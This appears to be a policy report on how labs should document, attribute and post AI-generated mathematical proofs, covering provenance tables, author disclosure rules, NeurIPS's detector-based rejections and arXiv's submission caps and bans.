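| Version | 2. Version 1 did not credit Paper A for the argument in Lemma 3. |
| Model | Model X, internal version of March 4; not available to the public |
| Prompt | One prompt, published in full. It contained the problem and a request for a proof, with no hints. |
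| Reasoning | Two-page summary. Choosing points at random gave about 0.47n. The model tried induction, abandoned it, and reached 9n/25 by a counting argument. |
| Time and cost | Four hours and $350 for this proof; $21,000 for all the problems attempted |
| Choice of problem | On March 1, a staff member took all 60 open problems from two surveys of graph theory. The lab knew of no unpublished work on this one. |
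| Other attempts | One attempt at each of the 60 problems: 7 solved, 53 unsolved. Full list published. |
| Human contributions | Staff wrote the prompt and edited the introduction. They added nothing to the argument. |
| Sources | Paper A: origin of the argument in Lemma 3. Paper B: previous best bound. Paper C: Theorem 2, which the proof uses. |
| Dependent results | Manuscript 14 in the same release uses this theorem. |
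| Formalization | Complete except for Theorem 2 of Paper C, which the Lean version takes as an assumption |

The verification status is separate, so that readers don't mistake a detailed history for a thorough check.

| Checked by | What they checked |
|---|---|
| A program, mechanically | Two Lean kernels accepted the proof, which uses only the three standard axioms. Comparator confirmed that it proves the theorem in the challenge file, including the assumption from Paper C. |
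| A program, using a language model | A model that had no part in writing the proof compared the English theorem with the Lean version and found no mismatch. |
| A person | A graph theorist outside the lab, whose name is public, compared the theorem, the assumption and four definitions with their Lean versions. A staff member read the 12 papers closest to the main ideas. |
| Nobody | The written proofs of Lemmas 5 to 9; the remark in the introduction that some networks need exactly 9n/25 points; whether unpublished work already contains the theorem. Nobody at the lab rechecked Paper C's proof of Theorem 2. |

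Calling this paper "Lean-verified" would be misleading, because the Lean proof assumes Theorem 2 of Paper C and doesn't cover the remark about networks that need exactly 9n/25 points. A lab will be most tempted to leave out the last row, but it would probably be the most useful one to a specialist with a few hours to spend, who could start by looking for a network that needs 9n/25 points.

The sign error that led OpenAI to withdraw three of the October manuscripts showed why it matters to list the results that depend on a paper, although AGMAI's technical list doesn't include them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the withdrawals and the reason for them in a public history file. If every record lists the results that depend on its paper, readers can quickly find out how far an error spreads.

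If a finding comes from data, its record would also need the exact version of the dataset, the code, and every analysis the model ran, including those that produced no finding. The row listing what nobody has checked would often include how the original researchers collected the data.

### How the October 6 release compares

AGMAI published its recommendations only a week before OpenAI released the 722 manuscripts, but OpenAI had already been consulting the group and said it had drawn on the advice. The comparison below relies mainly on OpenAI's announcement and may miss details that appear only in the repository.

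| AGMAI's request | What OpenAI provided | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for earlier ideas | A promise of better citations in future releases | Partly, at best |
| Conventional, readable papers | Manuscripts, with a promise of better exposition in future releases | Partly |
| Name of the model | "An internal frontier model" | No |
| Prompts | No mention of them | Apparently not |
| Reasoning summary for each result | Ten summaries for 372 families | Mostly not |
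| Time and cost | Estimates in terms of ChatGPT Pro use, averaging about three hours; no price | Partly |
| Formalization and its status | Lean versions of many proofs, and a warning that others might contain errors | Partly |
| How the company chose the problems | No explanation | Apparently not |
| Number of failures | Statistics on the problems attempted | Mostly |

OpenAI did best at reporting failures, which a company has an obvious reason to hide. Of the roughly 4,000 problems that TechSpot mentions, the model left about 3,600 unsolved, though readers can't tell how hard those were. The unformalized proofs need careful checking because so many problems remained unsolved. If the model had offered a wrong proof of each one and OpenAI's checks had missed just 1% of them, the release would have contained about 36 false solutions.

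Some of the gaps would have been easy to fill. In August, OpenAI published a narration of the model's thinking for every solution, so it could presumably have produced more than ten summaries in October. Publishing the prompts would have been even easier, since most results reportedly came from a single prompt.

Better citations would have taken longer because they required tracing the ideas in 372 families of proofs. OpenAI was under pressure to publish quickly after its September announcement, but it could have first published the proofs whose citations were ready, then the others as it finished checking their sources.

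## Naming authors and disclosing the use of AI

A lab that has written up an AI-generated result has to decide whose names go on the paper. Authors normally get credit for finding a result and have to answer for it. When a model finds the result, the people who can answer for it may not deserve the credit, and sometimes nobody can answer for it.

### Why a model can't be an author

Publishers took a position on AI authorship within months of ChatGPT's release. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE, 2023), which advises journals, decided that an AI tool can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for the work. A tool also can't declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement, because it isn't a legal entity. The human authors are liable for the whole paper, including any part a tool produced, and must disclose which tool they used and how.

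Under similar rules from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, *Use of AI by Authors*, authors describe their AI use in both the cover letter and the paper, and editors may treat hiding it as misconduct. The committee also forbids citing AI-generated material as a primary source. That is sensible for a medical claim, which a chatbot may have invented, but it would be odd in mathematics, where someone who builds on one of OpenAI's October manuscripts may have nothing else to cite.

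*AI Content Peer Review Strained as 100+ Publishers Act* (Blake, 2026) describes a tracker of 50 publisher policies. Of these, 46 rule out AI authors and 45 require disclosure of AI use. The policies differ on where the disclosure goes and whether routine language editing must be disclosed.

In August 2026 Springer Nature began sorting AI use by risk, with green for permitted uses, amber for uses that need caution and red for forbidden ones. Under *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026), using a model to polish language is green. Having a model suggest a method is amber, so authors have to check the suggestion and disclose it. Using a model for "core research reasoning without disclosure" is red.

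Disclosure alone would probably not make an AI-generated proof acceptable to a journal, because the red category also includes AI use that "replaces accountable human contribution". The journal would probably also want a person who had done enough work on the proof to answer for it.

When OpenAI released its ten August results, it argued that claiming human authorship of a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent both the system's contribution and what human intellectual work is. The company took responsibility for correctness but credited the mathematical arguments to its model.

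Publishers and OpenAI agree that nobody should pass off a machine's proof as their own. But publishers don't allow an AI model to be listed as an author, and OpenAI doesn't allow people to be listed as authors when the proof is wholly AI-generated, so such a proof can't have an author under both sets of rules.

A company can do part of an author's job, as OpenAI did when it withdrew three faulty manuscripts from October. But in August it took responsibility only for correctness, while the complaints about those papers were that they didn't credit earlier work.

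### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians set out their position in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published on June 2, 2026. A working group of 16 people drafted it over eight months, after a conference at Leiden University's Lorentz Center. More than 2,600 people have signed it.

The drafters want every paper to include a section called "Tool and computational resource disclosure". It would cover language models, proof assistants such as Lean, and other mathematical software. This is broader than most publishers' rules, and it may make disclosing the use of a language model less awkward, because everyone who ran a computer algebra program would fill in the same section.

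The group notes that models often return ideas without their sources. It says mathematicians who use a model therefore have to make an extra effort to find those sources, and should state in the paper if they can't trace them satisfactorily. Otherwise readers may take a missing citation as a claim that the idea is new.

The human authors are responsible for citations as well as proofs. The drafters also want credit to stay with humans, because AI can hide the collective human labor behind a result without replacing it. OpenAI expressed respect for the declaration's signers but credits its model with the arguments.

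Both sides have a point. The employee who prompted the model did not discover the August sphere-packing proof, but the proof depends on an argument that Stephen Miller and his collaborator discovered. The paper could state that the model assembled the proof and that this argument came from their 2016 paper.

The declaration isn't binding, and it assumes that a paper has human authors. It suggests that professional organizations might require a human description of the central argument, a formal proof where appropriate, or outside review before submission. A journal could use these rules to reject a paper that nobody can explain, but they would not stop a company from posting it on GitHub.

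### Who answers for the paper

Suppose a number theorist proves a theorem, writes it up in her third language and uses a model to improve the English. She is the author. Springer Nature's *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* asks her to declare the copy editing, which takes one sentence. The main risk is that the model may change her meaning. If it shortens "for all sufficiently large *n*" to "for all *n*", the theorem may become false, and she is responsible for noticing the error.

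Suppose she finds the proof during three weeks of conversation with a model. She proposes an approach, and the model finds a counterexample to her first statement. She weakens the statement, the model proves the key lemma, and she repairs a gap in its proof. She can still be the author if she has studied the lemma until she could defend it in a seminar. But Springer Nature's rule on core reasoning requires her to tell readers that the lemma's proof came from the model.

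If she has co-authors, they share this duty. Harvard CMSA recommends that authors who don't specify separate roles collectively understand the paper "at a granular level" and take responsibility for its claims. They still have these duties if they check the proof with Lean or an AI reviewer.

The hardest case is when a student pastes an open problem into a model and gets back a correct, Lean-verified proof that he can't follow. He could sign a journal's form and accept liability for the paper. But he couldn't answer a referee's questions, tell whether the main idea was already known, or explain the proof to anyone who wants to use it. If an AI company's employee had typed the prompt, the company could correct or withdraw the paper, but it might understand the proof no better than the student.

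The simplest solution is to separate who found the argument from who takes responsibility for the paper. The listed authors would be people who can take that responsibility, and a sentence on the first page would state that a model produced the proof. A student who spent a month learning the argument could then be listed as an author, and readers would know that the student had explained the proof but not discovered it.

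Until someone understands the proof, the lab can post it online without authors and name a person who will handle corrections. It shouldn't send the proof to a journal, and AGMAI advises the same. One drawback of separating the two roles is that people who never open the paper may still credit the student with the discovery, because a list of publications shows only the names.

### Describing how much the model did

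The statement "we used an AI system" is equally true whether the AI polished a draft, took part in a three-week conversation or answered a single prompt. Several groups have proposed ways to make disclosures more specific.

Researchers at Google DeepMind have suggested rating each result on two scales, one for the AI's autonomy, from mainly human work through collaboration to essentially autonomous work, and one for novelty, from negligible to a landmark breakthrough. Separate scales are useful because publicity tends to conflate the two, and a model can solve an unimportant problem entirely by itself. But a lab that rates its own results has a reason to rate them too highly on both scales, and it is unclear how many human hints turn autonomous work into collaboration.

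The same researchers proposed a human–AI interaction card, which summarizes the important exchanges between the people and the model. A reader can see whether the decisive idea appeared in a prompt or in the model's reply.

Harvard CMSA borrows contributor roles from laboratory science, such as investigation, validation and writing. With these roles, readers know whom to ask about each part of a paper. Because the roles describe people, a model's contribution would appear only as a gap, such as a paper with nobody listed under investigation.

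Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, recommends that authors disclose what AI did, such as searching the literature, looking for counterexamples, repairing a proof or drafting text. The computer scientist Kretschmer (2026) opens *On AI Disclosures* with a good example. He names the model he used and says it helped him find examples and legal precedents, reminded him of words he could define but not recall, and helped with the bibliography, while he wrote all the text himself.

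Guo would normally leave product names out of the public statement, to avoid advertising them, and keep technical details in a separate provenance record. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, by contrast, requires authors to name the tool. Readers need the name because models differ greatly in reliability, but they can get it from the provenance record.

The table below applies each proposal to the number theorist's three-week conversation.

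| Proposal | What the paper would state | What readers still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and novelty levels | Human–AI collaboration; publishable research | Which parts came from the model |
| Interaction card | Her approach, the model's counterexample, her weaker statement, the model's lemma, her repair | How thoroughly she checked the rest |
| Contributor roles | Investigation, validation and writing: the number theorist | That a model proved the key lemma |
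| Disclosure by function | AI found a counterexample and proved the key lemma | Who thought of the approach |

A referee would probably find disclosure by function most useful, because it shows which lemma needs the closest reading. The levels are better for sorting hundreds of results at once. An interaction card gives the fullest account, but someone has to condense three weeks of messages into a page. For a proof from a single prompt, the card takes almost no work.

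### How often authors disclose

All of these proposals depend on authors telling the truth, and so far few have disclosed their use of AI. In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-assisted Academic Writing* (PNAS), He and Bu (2026) examined the policies of 5,114 journals and estimated how much AI-written text appeared in 5.2 million papers. About 70% of the journals had an AI policy, which nearly always required disclosure. AI writing grew about as fast in those journals as in the rest. That is a poor test of the policies, though, because a disclosure requirement still allows authors to use AI.

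A full-text search by He and Bu of 75,172 papers published since 2023 found that 76 of them, about 0.1%, disclosed AI help with writing in the methods or acknowledgments. The rate had risen to 0.43% by the first quarter of 2025, but the estimated share of AI content was roughly 17%, about 40 times higher.

Some of the papers without a published disclosure broke no rule. A few journals collect disclosures in a cover letter or submission form that readers never see, and some have exempted light editing, which the detection method can't distinguish from using a model to write the paper. Many of the papers would also have been in progress before their journal had a policy.

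Even so, the figures give little evidence that AI policies increase disclosure. 70% of journals had a policy, and two-thirds of the papers with disclosures appeared in those journals, which is about what one would expect if the policies made no difference. This comparison is rough because some journals publish far more papers than others.

Authors disclose more when a journal asks them directly. *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) reports disclosure rates of 3.3% to 5.7% for manuscripts submitted to the JAMA Network and BMJ medical journals. Those rates are about ten times what He and Bu found in early 2025, though in different journals, and they probably still understate actual use. At the JAMA journals, 68% of those who disclosed had used AI to correct or refine their language. Few authors seem to disclose more substantial uses.

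### What authors lose by disclosing

Authors have some reason to fear that disclosing AI use will count against them. *AI Disclosure Without Protection* describes a controlled experiment by Li and colleagues in which disclosure lowered the average rating of a manuscript's quality and made evaluators disagree more. Both effects were larger when AI had generated content than when it had done minor editing.

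Part of that penalty may be reasonable. A reviewer can't see how carefully an author checked a model's work, so learning that a model wrote the analysis is a good reason to look harder at it, but not to mark down an argument the reviewer has already followed and found sound. *AI Disclosure Without Protection* analyzes 15 policy documents from ten publishers, conferences and other organizations, and finds detailed duties for authors but little guidance for reviewers on how to read a disclosure fairly.

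Some authors pay to hide their AI use instead. The owner of a company that edits academic manuscripts writes in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Why Authors Aren't Disclosing AI Use and What Publishers Should Not Do* (2026) that requests to "de-AI" texts are rising sharply. Many researchers apparently see AI use as similar to plagiarism, so they try to make it undetectable. The requests show that there is demand for this service, although a company that sells it sees an unusual sample of authors.

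In *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures*, Turner (2026) argues against mandatory disclosure because honest authors have to explain themselves, dishonest ones leave the disclosure box blank, and an editor has to check the evidence either way. Turner cites the *Journal of the American College of Cardiology*, which doesn't require AI disclosures but still expects authors to describe in their methods any AI used in the research itself.

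Exempting light editing from disclosure seems sensible. Once most authors use AI to tidy their prose, a reviewer learns almost nothing from a statement that they did so, but knowing that a model proved the key lemma helps the reviewer decide what to check most closely. The Scientist's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* quotes a critic, Glynn, who calls failure to disclose "a lie" and wants publishers to end exemptions for light editing because nobody can say where it stops. He is right that the boundary is vague, but requiring authors to disclose every small correction would make the disclosures that matter harder to notice.

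Guo proposes assessing papers by subtracting from an author's credit anything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if the author did it by hand. Authors would then gain nothing by concealing a model's help. But a student who spent a year on a lemma would lose the credit as soon as a new model could prove it, which seems a lot to lose for the sake of honest disclosure.

### When editors don't enforce the rule

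Kretschmer saw a disclosure rule fail while reviewing for the 2027 edition of SODA, a leading conference on algorithms. At least 12 of the 42 papers he handled were poor and relied heavily on AI. Half of these were easy to spot. Another got good scores from experts who read its polished opening pages but did not notice that the later proofs were empty.

In one case, the authors admitted they had never read their own paper. They had submitted it to see whether an AI-generated paper could get past human reviewers, and planned to train their model on the reviews. SODA required authors to disclose AI use, but Kretschmer found the requirement too vague to be useful. Authors who broke it were rarely disciplined, and only a few of those who disclosed AI use gave enough detail to help reviewers. He concludes that conferences need a stricter, more detailed rule.

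A detailed rule won't help if editors ignore violations. In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, Munger (2026), a social scientist who also edits a journal, writes that he was asked three times in two months to review papers he judged to be largely or substantially AI-generated. All three journals required disclosure, but the authors had disclosed nothing or had understated AI's role. Munger reported each case, but the editors declined to act every time, and some told him that their publisher did not allow formal enforcement.

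He identified the AI writing mainly by its style, so he could be wrong about a particular paper. But the editors' refusal is a problem even if he is wrong, because they apparently didn't try to find out. A rule that nobody enforces puts honest authors at a disadvantage, since only they face the drawbacks of disclosing.

Munger proposes that editors reject badly written papers for being badly written, without mentioning AI. Editors can do this quickly and without accusing anyone of lying. But it would not have caught the SODA paper with the polished opening, and it could hurt people who write awkwardly in a second language and use no AI.

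### How NeurIPS enforced its rule

The machine learning conference NeurIPS tried strict enforcement in its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. Authors could use AI in their research, but they had to write the paper themselves, using AI only for copy editing and similar small changes. They also had to declare how they had used AI. According to a NeurIPS blog post (NeurIPS, 2026), the track's chairs checked 969 submissions with Pangram, the detector that the task force at *Organization Science* had used on abstracts.

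Pangram divides a paper into passages, usually of 250 to 350 words, and estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text. It flags a passage if the probability is above 75%. A paper's score is the percentage of its passages that Pangram flags, so a score of 100% doesn't mean that AI wrote every word. At first, 273 papers, or 28.2%, scored 100%.

The chairs worried that one AI-written sentence could cause Pangram to flag a long passage, so they repeated the test with passages of about 100 words. The share of papers scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. They used the shorter passages for their decisions:

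| Score | Other conditions | Decision | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | None | Rejected without review | 77 |
| At least 80% | An author had another rejected paper, or had submitted several solo papers with at least one above this score | Rejected without review | 79 |
| At least 50% | Authors denied using AI or declared nothing | Rejected without review | 22 |
| 80–90% | None | Authors asked for evidence | 123 |

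In all, the chairs rejected 178 papers, normally with no right of appeal. For the other 123 papers, authors had until June 15 to show how they had written them. They had to supply an online version history with a draft from before they used AI, a draft from just after the heaviest AI editing, and the final paper. They also had to show that AI had added no new substance and that people had checked its edits. The chairs would consider equivalent evidence.

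The rule for scores above 50% gave authors a reason to be honest, because an author with a score of 60% was better off admitting to AI help than denying it. With the shorter passages, Pangram flagged at least half the text in about 600 papers, but the chairs acted against only 301. The other 300 or so remained under consideration, apparently because their authors had declared some AI use.

#### The risk of false accusation

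The chairs cite audits that found Pangram's false positive rate to be below 0.1%. They also ran it themselves on 159 papers from a 2022 conference held before ChatGPT existed, and all scored below 50%. By the usual 95% standard, that result can't rule out a false positive rate of nearly 2%, or about 18 papers in a track of this size. The number wrongly rejected is probably much lower, because most of the rejections required a score of at least 80%.

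A person's style is much the same from one page to the next, so whatever causes Pangram to misclassify one passage may cause it to misclassify the rest. If its errors were independent, an author who hadn't used AI would almost never reach 80%, because dozens of passages would have to be misclassified by chance. Blake notes that commercial detectors often misclassify formal prose by people who aren't native English speakers.

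Pangram may wrongly flag authors who used AI only as the rules allowed, because AI copy editing can change a lot of wording. Tests on old papers written without AI don't measure this risk. The chairs had a model edit ten short passages in various permitted ways, and Pangram flagged none of them. Ten passages are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of about one in four for any one kind of editing.

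The conditions attached to the scores could also be unfair. An author with a score of 85% could normally appeal, but not if a co-author had another paper rejected. A careful researcher could therefore have a paper rejected because of a colleague's other work. And people who write on their own computers may have no version history to show, even if they wrote every word. Conferences that plan to ask for drafts should tell authors before they start writing.

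Rejection is a much smaller penalty than a finding of misconduct, which can end a career. The US Office of Research Integrity advises institutions that they need evidence beyond an AI detector to prove misconduct. NeurIPS was enforcing a condition of submission, so it could reasonably accept weaker evidence. But offering everyone an appeal would have added a safeguard for little extra work, since NeurIPS would have had to read at most 178 more sets of drafts, one for each rejected paper.

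Even a perfect detector of AI writing would miss many AI-generated results. The student with a one-prompt proof could rewrite it in his own words, and Pangram would correctly classify the text as human-written. The number theorist who proved her own theorem but had a model rewrite her English might get a high score for AI writing.

To check disclosures about how AI was used to produce results, editors would do better to ask for prompts, early drafts, calculations and notes. A journal could request these for a random 5% of submissions. Someone who submitted ten papers with false disclosures would have about a 40% chance of being asked at least once, and nobody would come under suspicion because of their prose.

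## Choosing where to post the results

Mathematicians look for new work on arXiv first, but a lab with hundreds of results that nobody understands yet will have to post most of them elsewhere. arXiv doesn't accept papers without a human author, and it has tightened its rules four times since October 2025.

### arXiv's rules since October 2025

In October 2025 arXiv stopped taking surveys and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. Authors have to supply proof of acceptance, and The Decoder reports that arXiv will probably reject papers without it. A model can write a passable survey without discovering anything, and arXiv was receiving very many surveys. The rule covers only computer science, so a lab could post a survey of its new results in geometry without peer review, but a survey of what the disproof of the Exponential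 Time Hypothesis means for algorithms would have to pass peer review first.

Since January 2026, new arXiv authors have needed an endorsement from someone who already publishes there. Before that, an academic email address was enough, 404 Media reported (Gault, 2026).

In May, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a model's output. His examples, reported by 404 Media, include references to papers that don't exist and stray notes that the model wrote to the author, such as a reminder to replace placeholder data with actual results. After the ban, these authors can post on arXiv only papers that a reputable journal or conference has accepted.

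Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a somewhat milder penalty to CERN Courier (2026) in July. Authors can ask arXiv to reinstate them after the year, and only some must first submit peer-reviewed papers, typically three. He also said arXiv was enforcing its existing standards rather than a new rule.

arXiv usually holds all the co-authors of a paper responsible, provided they agreed to be listed. This is a serious risk for a lab that puts the same team leader's name on every paper. Suppose one in 277 of the lab's manuscripts contains an invented reference, the rate that Maxim Topaz's team found in biomedical papers from early 2026. A release of 722 manuscripts would then have about a 93% chance of containing at least one, and the team leader could lose access to arXiv for a year. The lab can avoid this by having a program look up every reference and a person check the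 ones it can't find.

Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can apply the ban widely. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), he says that thousands of new manuscripts a year are likely to contain invented references, and that arXiv's staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. Careless authors have little to fear if arXiv punishes only a few of them. A famous lab should still expect stricter treatment than most authors, because arXiv also acts on readers' complaints and a big release attracts many readers.

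The cap on submissions took effect on October 1, 2026. Each person may submit two new papers per calendar month and have three active at once. 闻乐 (2026), who goes through arXiv's answers to common questions, adds several details:

- A rejected paper uses up one of the two slots, because moderators have spent time on it.
- A paper that the submitter deletes before arXiv announces it doesn't count.
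- The two slots cover the whole of arXiv, so nobody can submit two papers in algebra and two more in computer science.
- arXiv makes no exception for conference deadlines and advises authors to plan ahead.

The limit of three active papers dates from 2024 and now matters mainly when moderators are slow to decide. Someone whose two October papers are still on hold in November can submit only one more until arXiv deals with one of them. New versions of a paper already on arXiv don't count toward the limit, but after the fifth version authors can post only one new version a week.

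### Posting 722 manuscripts at two a month

arXiv's general rules give "each author" two new submissions a month, which could mean that a paper with five authors uses up a slot for all five. In practice the cap applies only to the person who submits the paper. Boboris announced it as a limit on "all submitters and categories", and arXiv advises co-authors to agree among themselves on who will submit.

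One person would therefore need 361 months, or just over 30 years, to post OpenAI's 722 October manuscripts, and fifteen and a half years to post just one paper for each of the 372 families. But 30 employees could post all 722 manuscripts in just over a year, and 361 employees could do it in a month. Any rejected papers would add to these times.

telescoper (2026), an academic blogger, expects large collaborations to get around the cap in this way. A lab that did so would be following the rule as arXiv explains it, but the moderators would have just as many papers to read as if there were no cap.

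A lab can't count on using an outside agent either. Under arXiv's rules on *third party submission*, proxy submitters, who post papers on behalf of authors, can submit at most ten papers a day without prior approval, and arXiv may remove excessive numbers from the queue all at once. At ten a day, 722 manuscripts would take 73 days. But arXiv wrote that rule before the cap, which covers all submitters, so a lab should ask arXiv before relying on it.

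#### Papers that nobody vouches for

Finding 361 people to submit the papers would be easier than finding people willing to sign them as authors. arXiv's *Policies for Format Requirements* call for a list of authors and forbid anonymous submissions. arXiv also says that papers shouldn't list an AI tool as an author, and that everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for all of it, however they produced it. Those rules exclude an AI-generated proof that nobody is willing to sign, even if Lean has verified every step.

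An employee could sign a proof without understanding it, and arXiv's moderators would have no practical way to find out. But the employee would be responsible for any uncredited ideas or misleading explanations in it, and would struggle to notice them.

If a lab posts only papers that someone understands, the cap is hardly a problem, because a mathematician who needs a month to learn one family of results will seldom have more than two papers to submit.

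### Is the cap fair?

Dietterich, who also chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, defends the cap as fairer to careful authors. In a statement quoted by Gault, he says that a relatively small proportion of authors submit large numbers of poor papers, and that good papers can wait days or weeks as a result. Before October, moderators limited such authors one at a time, at their discretion. Boboris says they could do this because there was an obvious practical limit to how many papers one person could write. Nobody knows where that limit is now, so arXiv applied a cap to everybody. It calls the cap a "stopgap" while it improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

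Avasthi replies that if a small proportion of authors cause the trouble, arXiv should act against them. Under the cap, a laboratory that finishes three papers after two years of work has to hold one back, and so does a student who wants to post three thesis chapters. A paper mill can avoid the cap by submitting under different names. Authors may also keep unusual work to themselves, since a rejection uses up half their monthly allowance. arXiv hasn't said what would lead it to lift the cap.

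She also objects to arXiv's request for work that is "complete, polished, and ready to be shared." A failed experiment or a single figure with its data may save another laboratory months of work. Journals seldom accept either, so a preprint server is a natural place for them.

In *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*, Cutts (2026) has less sympathy for very prolific authors. A paper a week is 52 a year, more than twice the cap of 24, which doesn't count papers that a co-author submits. Few people can write more than 24 good papers a year even with AI, so Avasthi's point about timing seems stronger than her point about productivity.

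arXiv could deal with the timing by letting people save unused slots. The laboratory with three papers could then post them all on the same day, and its yearly allowance would stay the same. To prevent a rush before conference deadlines, arXiv could let each person save no more than two or three.

Avasthi would prefer better tools to any cap. Real research leaves behind data, code, protocols and old drafts, which honest authors can easily attach and which are hard to fake in bulk. She suggests that arXiv move papers with such records through quickly and use software to check, for example, whether the statistics match the data. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that arXiv has plenty of possible tools. But testing them and building them into a working system is hard, especially because they soon go out of date as AI improves and users adapt. That is a good reason for a temporary cap, but not for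 a permanent one, because arXiv will always have new tools to test.

The first month gives little sign that the cap reduced the load. At the recent growth rate of about 40% a year, submissions would have risen from 40,363 in September to about 41,500 in October. Times Higher Education reported a slightly higher total, 42,152, though October's extra day could account for the difference.

Those 42,152 papers must have come from at least 21,076 people, if everyone kept to the limit. The total can still grow as more people submit. Suppose that 300 people had each been sending ten papers a month. The cap would cut their total from 3,000 to 600, a drop of 2,400, or about 6% of arXiv's monthly submissions. No drop of that size is visible in October. Either very prolific authors accounted for fewer papers than in this example, or they found other people to submit for them, or growth elsewhere hid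 the drop.

The monthly total is also a poor measure of whether the cap did what arXiv wanted. If the cap kept out 700 terrible papers that would each have taken a moderator an hour, it may have been worthwhile even though other papers replaced them in the total. arXiv could settle much of the argument by publishing how many people reached the limit and its rejection rate before and after October 1.

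### AGMAI's criteria for a repository

Suppose a mathematician's paper relies on Theorem 3 of a lab's manuscript. A year later the lab discovers a mistake and replaces the file with a version in which Theorem 3 has an extra assumption. Readers of the mathematician's paper need to know which version she used and be able to find it, even if the lab has since deleted the collection.

*Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* recommends repositories that would prevent this. They should be outside the lab's control, give each paper a citable identifier, record every revision and allow public comments. Alonso considers independent repositories one of the document's main proposals. Labs can ignore these recommendations, since AGMAI has no decision-making power at any company.

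#### A company's GitHub repository

GitHub handles revisions well because its underlying software, Git, stores every change and gives each version a unique identifier. Anyone can download the whole history, so copies of a deleted collection may survive on other people's computers. Readers can also report errors publicly if the owner allows it.

The weakness is that the company owns the repository, so it can delete manuscripts, rewrite the history or turn off comments. Links to GitHub may also stop working. OpenAI recorded its October withdrawals in a public history file, but readers were relying on the company to record its own mistakes honestly, and another company might not.

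GitHub is still convenient while a lab is correcting its papers every day. The lab can keep its working copy there and deposit each released version in an independent archive, such as Zenodo, a free archive run by CERN, the European physics laboratory. Zenodo gives each version its own DOI, a permanent identifier that journals already use. A lab could create one record per manuscript, so that other authors can cite the source of a particular theorem without citing all 722 papers. Zenodo mainly stores files, so the lab would still need somewhere for readers to discuss the papers.

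#### arXiv

No AI company controls arXiv, and it keeps earlier versions when authors post a correction. Its identifiers are permanent, but according to *Availability of submissions*, arXiv assigns them only when it announces a paper and won't provide them early or backdate them. A lab therefore can't include the identifier in a press release it writes the day before the announcement. If the lab's papers depend on each other, the first versions can't cite one another by identifier, so the authors will have to add the identifiers in a second version.

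arXiv is weaker on public comments. Under its *Policies for specific content types*, someone who wants to comment on a paper there has to write another paper, which moderators screen like any other submission, although it can be shorter. The original authors may post a reply on the same terms. This suits a mathematician who has found a counterexample, but hardly anyone will write a paper to report a missing minus sign. A comment probably also uses up one of the reader's two monthly slots.

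Harvard CMSA recommends that mathematicians build "connected, curated mathematical repositories" and develop formats for databases, interactive work and exposition. For AI-generated results, such a repository could keep the original proof, the Lean code, readers' corrections and a specialist's later explanation on one page. Readers may now have to look for these in four different places.

### ProofForum

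Marco Trombetti, a mathematician at the University of Naples, has been building a site for AI-generated proofs with a few friends and colleagues. In *ProofForum*, Trombetti (2026) describes it as something like a GitHub for proofs. People post an AI-generated argument, and others look for gaps, repair them, point out earlier work, simplify the proof or eventually certify that it seems correct. He wants the site to show who generated a result, who checked it and who made it understandable, since they deserve different kinds of credit.

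ProofForum is independent of the AI labs and exists for public comment, so it meets two of AGMAI's criteria better than a company's repository does. A lab should check that ProofForum also offers permanent identifiers and a full record of revisions. If it doesn't, the lab can deposit a copy of the results in Zenodo and link to the discussion.

Trombetti also wants to reduce duplicated work. If ten groups each spend $500 asking a model to solve the same problem, they have spent $4,500 more than they needed to. A public record of what others have tried could save most of that money, particularly if it includes failures. The record would have to give the model and the date, because a problem that one model couldn't solve in March may be easy for another in September.

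The difficulty will be finding readers. Trombetti has posted AI-generated solutions to problems from the Kourovka Notebook, a well-known list of open problems in group theory, and says he hasn't checked every detail. He regards this as part of the experiment, and hopes that someone who cares about one of the problems will read the proof. That may happen for a few famous problems, but an unchecked proof takes minutes to post and can take days to check. The database of Erdős problems already has many proofs that no expert has vouched for.

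ProofForum could help by asking people to check one proof for every proof they post, or by listing Lean-verified proofs first. A lab that has a Lean version of its proof should therefore post it with the written argument.

### Servers that accept or refuse AI-written work

Some servers accept papers by AI systems. aiXiv, for example, accepts work produced by large language models, according to Philip Cohen, who directs the social science preprint server SocArXiv. A lab can post there without pretending that an employee wrote the paper, but it should still name a person who will answer questions and correct mistakes. Before relying on such a server, a lab should check, as with ProofForum, that it provides permanent identifiers, keeps old versions and has a place for comments.

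Specialists may not look for good results on a server that takes whatever a model produces. A proof of a major conjecture will attract attention wherever it appears, but a useful lemma could go unread for years. A better way to publish the lemma would be to find one specialist willing to learn the argument and post an account of it on arXiv.

SocArXiv, by contrast, stopped accepting papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, except for some empirical studies of AI in society. It wanted to relieve its moderators and have time to write a policy, which it released in March 2026. Cohen says the policy's aims include keeping out fraud, reducing the amount of text generated by language models and encouraging authors to disclose their tools honestly. He is happy for authors whose work doesn't fit to post it elsewhere, such as on aiXiv.

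Cohen and Avasthi disagree about who should do the screening. SocArXiv insists on human judgment and, in Cohen's words, won't enter "a technological arms race" against the people who run the AI systems. Avasthi wants arXiv to use AI to handle the surge that AI caused. Human judgment seems better for deciding whether a study asks a sensible question, but software can check more quickly whether the references exist, which leaves moderators more time for the study itself.

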